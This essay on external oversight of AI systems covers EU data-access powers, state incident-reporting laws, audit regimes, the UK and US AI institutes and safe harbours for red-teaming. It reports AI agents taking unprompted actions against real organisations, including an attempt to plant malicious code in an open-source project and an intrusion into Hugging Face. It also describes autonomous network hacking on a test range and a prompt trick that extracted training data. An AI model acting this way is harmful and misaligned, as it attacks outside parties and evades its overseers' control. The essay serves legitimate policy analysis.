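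The 2025 decision against X concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms barred them from collecting it automatically, and the Commission found that X also unnecessarily obstructed those who applied for access. The other two breaches concerned X's paid "verified" badges and its advertising archive. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so researchers waited about two years for a decision. In October 2025, the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome.

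This record suggests that a right to data needs quick enforcement as well as large fines, because two years is a long time on a social network and covers several generations of AI models. The Digital Services Act is also limited to platforms, so a researcher could use it to study how an AI system recommends posts, but not to see OpenAI's test records. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40, so it gives an academic who suspects a fault in a frontier model no right to demand data from the developer.

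### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law defines this as one of four things:

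- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under California law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. About 700 agents broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, but injured nobody. The attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting, as Goyal and colleagues note, so California had no right to be told about it.

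The narrow definition depends mainly on how much damage an incident happened to cause, even though the most useful warnings come from incidents that could have been worse. It spares the state thousands of trivial reports, but a better trigger for reporting would be what the model did, such as whether it entered an outsider's computers without permission.

The penalty is small for the companies concerned. Suppose reporting an incident honestly would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and the state has a one-in-five chance of discovering a cover-up. With a $1 million maximum, the expected penalty for silence is at most $200,000, far less than the loss from reporting. If the maximum were 3% of a $10 billion turnover, the expected penalty could reach $60 million. Real companies may be more honest than this suggests, because they also care about their reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

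Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law lets the state demand to test a model. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

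There is no comparable federal law. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Some of the federal bills would require audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is one of the bills before the House of Representatives. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from arbitrary bans, but the government would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent if it couldn't examine the model first.

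### An audit law that produced few audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates or decide promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law doesn't set a minimum or require the employer to fix a low one. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

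For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that wrongly decided it was exempt or one that is ignoring the law. An employer with a poor result could also avoid disclosing it by claiming that its recruiters made the real decisions.

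The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had relied on complaints and received only two, which is unsurprising because applicants often don't know that software was involved.

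Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of fines at $1,500 a day would come to about $550,000. The fines were therefore not obviously too low. The bigger problem was that an employer had almost no chance of being fined. An audit duty would work better if companies had to register every tool and justify any claim to an exemption, and if the regulator checked a random sample of those claims.

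### Contracts that forbid or protect testing

An ordinary contract can bar an outsider from testing an AI system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that was about to buy an AI product when it noticed a term forbidding any "test or review". The school got the term removed at the last minute, but a less careful customer would have agreed not to test whether the product worked.

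US federal agencies are better protected. The White House budget office requires them to test and monitor high-impact AI systems, and tells them not to sign contracts that would prevent this. Ho and colleagues argue that existing law on procurement and performance measurement already gives agencies much of the authority they need. Procurement rules can cover systems that the frontier laws don't, such as a benefits tool built on an old model. But they work only where the government is a customer, and an agency that likes a product may not want to look for its faults. A law could void any contract term that stops a customer from testing a system and reporting a danger to the authorities.

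### Burden, delay and trade secrets

Developers' objection that compulsory access costs too much is hard to believe for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost at most $600,000, or 0.12% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's main duties begin. Staff time adds to that, and companies would waste a lot of it if several governments asked similar questions in different formats. Kierans and colleagues argue that aviation's requirements for documentation and outside checks helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about their liability. Aircraft software changes much more slowly than AI models, so the comparison supports keeping good records more than fully inspecting every update. The cost objection is more convincing for small firms, which may have nobody to spare for a long information request.

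Whether a legal power delays a model's release depends on the power. A demand for documents needn't hold up a release, and the EU doesn't require developers to wait for its permission. An order to keep a model off the market does cause delay, and could be harmful if the model would have helped defenders find security flaws. The EU limits these interim orders to urgent cases in which the developer appears to have broken the law. Requiring every model to wait for an official evaluation would be much riskier while the evaluation unit has only 36 people. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend, so a mandatory test could delay a safe model or reassure people about a dangerous one.

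Trade secrets are a better reason to control what an authority does with information than to deny it access. Under the EU's rules for proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim in each document and supply a version that others can read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If they disagree about whether material is confidential, the Commission can decide to disclose it after giving the company at least a week's notice. These rules come close to the redaction rules that voluntary assessments lack, but the Commission decides disputes in which it is a party until someone goes to court.

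A regulator with copies of several companies' weights would also be an attractive target for thieves. The AI Office can avoid most of that risk by working on the developer's own computers, which its rules allow. It could also ask for less access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that where access to a model's internals isn't feasible, an auditor might negotiate for more data or computing power instead. That would often be a good exchange for measuring bias.

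Compulsion can also make people less open, a drawback that companies mention less often. OpenAI's researchers answered the outside investigators' questions openly, and some might have said much less to an official who could fine their employer. A company under orders can also answer only what the authority asked. The threat of a fine for incomplete answers helps only if the authority can tell that something is missing, which is a good reason to combine these powers with whistleblower protection and continued voluntary assessments.

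## Public institutes, licensed auditors and open research

A regulator that can demand a model's weights still needs people who know how to examine them. These experts could work in a government institute, in a state-licensed private firm, or in universities, newsrooms and non-profits that publish their findings. Licensing for auditors of frontier AI is still mostly a proposal, so the evidence about it comes from other industries.

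| | Public institute | Licensed private auditor | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong on security, with help from intelligence agencies | Could cover a whole company, but few firms can do it yet | Very broad, including rights and small languages, but uneven |
| Resources | Roughly $80 million a year in the UK, $10 million in the US | Fees or pooled funds | Grants and volunteers |
| Independence | Free of developers' money, exposed to politicians | Exposed to its clients | High, but companies can close accounts |
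| Reach | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Internal records and staff | Public products and open models |
| Power to act | Advice and publication | Can refuse a certificate | Publication |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It can't compel a developer to hand over a model. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has similar agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has also run attacks on the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

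AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest test of hacking ability so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for a model to attack, and represents an invented company that does sensitive research. Designers left a weak route into AISI's earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy had no such route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

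| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The conditions matter a lot, though. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several others:

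- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold inside the network.
- The network had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That left fewer ways in, but also less to search.
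- The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.

AISI can therefore say that these models can move through a well-designed network on their own when they start from a foothold inside it and no one is actively defending it, but not yet how well they break in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

The test is impressive evidence of public technical capacity. A government body obtained an unreleased model with its safeguards off, built a realistic target for it, and published its own mistake. Private evaluators can do comparable work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that require finding unknown flaws in real systems, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% at the level Irregular calls easy and from 17% to 39% at the hard level.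 Neither model solved any of the hardest ("elite") tasks, so Irregular's test can still measure further progress. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, but the first models to beat it succeeded every time. Unless AISI makes it harder, the range can now distinguish stronger models only by speed and cost.

AISI also had little time. According to Constantin, it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, far less than the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues consider a minimum. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results two weeks later. OpenAI had already given the model its highest cyber risk rating, and told The Guardian that it launched with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. AISI could have done little except say so if OpenAI had ignored the result.

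A public assessor can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 separate actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm, and it later published an account of its security changes and a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. AISI deserves credit for this openness, but it had the same conflict of interest as a developer investigating itself. A separate public body should lead the next such inquiry.

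### CAISSI and political pressure

The US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs the centre temporarily. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

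Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration was also reportedly planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

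The accounts rely on unnamed officials and describe who manages the staff. They don't report anyone changing a finding. Some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which it needs. Critics worry that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Unless the centre publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell which is happening.

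The administration also has a voluntary framework for testing AI models but has kept key documents about it secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to produce them. The public therefore has little way to learn which tests companies have accepted, who sees the results, or what happens after a bad result.

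The UK institute's position isn't secure either, because it sits inside a government department and ministers could decide which questions it asks, even without altering its findings. When they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Several rules would make it harder to pressure the institute. Parliament or Congress could give its head a fixed term, allow dismissal only for stated misconduct, and set the budget for several years at a time. The institute could announce the publication date before it starts a test. Official statisticians announce release dates in advance so that ministers can't quietly delay bad unemployment figures. Two countries could test a model together, with each free to publish. AISI and its US counterpart jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

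None of these protections stops a government from cancelling a test before it begins or leaving the top job empty. A duty to publish seems the most valuable of them, because other kinds of interference are easier to notice when reports normally come out on time.

### Private auditors and assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most frontier audits under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that leaving audits to the state would concentrate too much power. AISI is a partial counterexample because it is a well-funded public body that has kept up with the technical work. CAISI fits their argument better, although its troubles seem to come from money and politics rather than from anything that inherently prevents governments from testing models.

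The stronger reason to want auditors is that somebody has to examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an accurate assessment of one part can still misjudge the overall risk. An auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model, or test settings that the company changes the next week. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public product may also be secure while a copy of the model's weights is poorly protected elsewhere.

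They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The AALs differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe access for a single kind of test.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What readers can conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, key staff | Limited confidence about one system | Yes |
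| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Grey-box access, safety documents, computing records, staff interviews | Moderate confidence about systems and company practices | Expected during 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any concern | High confidence, with some protection against deceit | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Confidence that the company hasn't deceived the auditor on anything important | Not yet |

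Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally, with the leading companies moving to AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models came closer to AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews, but it addressed one question rather than the company's overall risk.

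The labels are useful because "audited" is vague without them. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. Financial auditors have long had trouble with this distinction because the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud. A law that requires audits should therefore make companies state the level wherever they advertise the result.

Some proposals would have the state approve the auditors. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. The original bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had earlier proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private regulators to achieve them. Competition might produce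 better methods, but if developers can choose their certifier and a certificate protects them in court, they have an incentive to choose the most lenient one.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Suppose a developer's system has a serious fault, and five licensed auditors each have an independent 70% chance of finding it. If a regulator assigns one of them, the developer has a 30% chance of a clean report. If the developer can secretly hire all five and publish the report it likes best, that chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The developer could save money by learning which auditor is the least thorough and hiring only that one.

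Secret shopping for auditors is fairly easy to prevent. A regulator could require developers to register each audit before work begins and to explain publicly why they ended any audit early. Developers could still choose a firm known to be lenient, so registration needs to be combined with random assignment or compulsory rotation of auditors. Both are difficult while so few firms can do the work. Brundage and colleagues also call for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

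They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to final government approval, and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. The argument is that an auditor much stricter than its rivals risks losing clients if they are free to leave. A common minimum standard, with a real threat of losing the licence, reduces the pressure to be lenient.

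How well this works depends on how often the board checks. If it repeats one audit in five and finds 70% of the faults the auditor let through, it has a 14% chance of exposing each bad audit. An auditor that passes ten faulty systems then has a 78% chance of exposure, but one that passes two has only a 26% chance. Since there are few frontier developers and audits, the board would have to repeat part of every audit, with the same access as the original auditor.

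A board can also set standards too early. Tests of whether a model hides its abilities are still unreliable, and an official list of approved tests could make a weak method compulsory for years. It would be better to begin with rules on conduct, such as access, conflicts of interest and disclosure, and leave test methods open. The government's right of final approval would also let an administration that preferred silence block the standards, so the board would need some of the same protections as a public institute.

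Customers and insurers could also reward strict auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and that insurers offer better terms to businesses using audited models. An insurer that pays claims for hacked networks has good reason to distrust a lenient auditor. It has much less reason to care about harms that lead to no claim, such as the loss to a family that doesn't know software rejected its application for a benefit.

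### Safe harbours and flaw reports

A researcher who tries to make a public chatbot misbehave may be breaking the company's terms of use. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers. They found that rules meant to deter misuse also deterred safety research, because testers risked losing their accounts or being sued. They asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or another independent party, rather than the company, vet researchers.

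A legal safe harbour can depend on what someone did, so that attackers can't get protection just by calling themselves researchers. A tester might qualify only if she used her own accounts, didn't keep other people's data, reported the flaw promptly and gave the developer time to fix it. Someone who sold the flaw to criminals would get no protection. Brundage and colleagues similarly want protections that depend on good practice and don't excuse real harm.

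*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows what outsiders can find. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to print text memorised from its training data, including real people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 worth of queries. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

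That disclosure went to one company, while the underlying problem (memorised data) affects many models. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a system closer to the one for software security:

- Researchers would use a standard form that identifies the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the people it could harm.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, including bias as well as security, and protect those who report them.
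- A coordinating body would pass each report to every developer and deployer it might concern.

Open research is best at finding harms that leave traces in outputs or in public. These include leaks of personal data, unequal treatment, ways around safeguards and poor performance in languages the developer neglected. Searches of the public internet can also reveal incidents, such as the one on the German wiki. But open researchers can't access agents' private reasoning, unreported near misses or internal-only models. Their coverage depends on what interests them and what a grant will pay for, so a lack of published findings about a system may only mean that nobody studied it.

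A safe harbour doesn't oblige the developer to fix the flaws that researchers report. Disclosure rules need to set a deadline after which researchers may publish, and to name a regulator who receives reports of dangerous flaws.

### Dividing the work on a new frontier model

The plan below is for a developer that will use a new model internally before selling it in the EU. Much of it goes beyond what the law requires.

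| When | Who examines | What | Who must act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before wide internal use | Licensed auditor | What AI agents may do, how staff monitor them, security of the weights | The developer's board restricts the model; if it refuses, the auditor tells the EU's AI Office |
| From 20 working days before release | Public institute | Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, with safeguards on and off | The developer adds safeguards or delays; the AI Office can intervene |
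| In the same period | Licensed auditor | Whether the tested version matches the product; a sample of the developer's own tests | The developer corrects its safety report; the auditor refuses a certificate if it doesn't |
| From release | Open researchers | Privacy, bias, neglected languages, ways around safeguards | The developer answers by a deadline; the coordinator alerts others |
| After a major change or incident | Auditor and institute | What changed, what went wrong, whether earlier results still apply | The AI Office restricts or withdraws the model if the developer doesn't fix it |

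Suppose the institute finds that, with safeguards off, the model can take over a well-defended network. The model might still be released, since the safeguards may be enough, but its safety now depends on them. The institute spends its remaining days trying to break the safeguards, and the auditor checks that every customer's version has them and that only vetted security firms can turn them off. Three weeks after release, a university team finds a prompt that defeats them. This might otherwise be treated as an ordinary flaw report, but the AI Office knows that the release was accepted because of these safeguards. It can therefore give the developer hours instead of weeks to fix the flaw, and restrict the model if the developer misses the deadline.

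This requires the AI Office to have the institute's unpublished results. Today a non-EU body such as AISI would need an agreement with the developer or the AI Office to share them. The developer should have to accept this sharing before testing starts.

### Dividing the work on a welfare-fraud system

An institute that specialises in hacking has little to offer a city that wants to use an AI system to choose which welfare claims to investigate. Assessing such a system requires statisticians, social-security lawyers and people who have been through an investigation.

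| When | Who examines | What | Who must act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Claimants' groups and the data protection authority | Legal basis, need for the system, less intrusive methods | The city council drops or narrows the plan |
| During a pilot | Licensed auditor chosen by the regulator | Errors by group, compared with caseworkers on the same kind of cases | The city doesn't launch |
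| Every year in use | Equality body and auditor | A random sample of cases, complaints, appeals and changes to the model | The city suspends the system; the market surveillance authority can order it to |
| At any time | Journalists, academics and legal-aid lawyers | Released documents, patterns across many claimants | The city investigates; courts decide individual cases |

Suppose the yearly check covers 5,000 honest women and 5,000 honest men, and the system wrongly flagged 300 of the women (6%) and 200 of the men (4%). A developer could close the gap by retraining the model, but that would not help the 500 people the city has already investigated. The city has to contact all of them, not just the 100 extra women, and repay anything it withheld. The equality body should set a date for this and check a sample of the repayments itself.

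The auditor also has to find out what caused the gap. If it was the city's own list of districts to check, the city can fix it, but if it was the model, other cities probably have the same problem and the developer must warn them. A flaw-reporting body would help too, because a small city can't easily find out who else bought the product.

### Staff and computing power

For tests like Zero Energy, skilled people are scarcer than computing power. If the median run is typical, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost about $2,000 in total, while the range took months of specialist work. But testing with too little computing power can give false reassurance. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, and Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time or tokens. White-box work needs more hardware, or access to the developer's.

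A rough calculation suggests that auditing frontier models would take a manageable number of people. If the industry released 20 major models a year, and each needed five auditors for three months, the work would take 25 full-time people. That is fewer than the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit, but it would be hard to find 25 people with the right skills and no recent ties to a developer. They would also be busier when several companies released models at once. If 2,000 local systems each needed one auditor for a month, the work would take about 167 full-time people. These auditors are easier to find, because far more statisticians and lawyers can examine a welfare model than can search a frontier model for hidden objectives.

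AISI helps other testers by giving away its main testing software, Inspect, as well as a program for following an agent's work through long transcripts and another that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia in which a lead auditor hires specialists for each part of an audit. Governments could lend researchers computing power so that they don't depend on free credits from the companies they study. CAISI would also benefit from more funding, as OpenAI itself has argued.

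Until more people are available to assess AI systems, public institutes and auditors should reserve their staff for examining unreleased models, internal records and incidents, and leave tests that require only a public product to universities and other outsiders.
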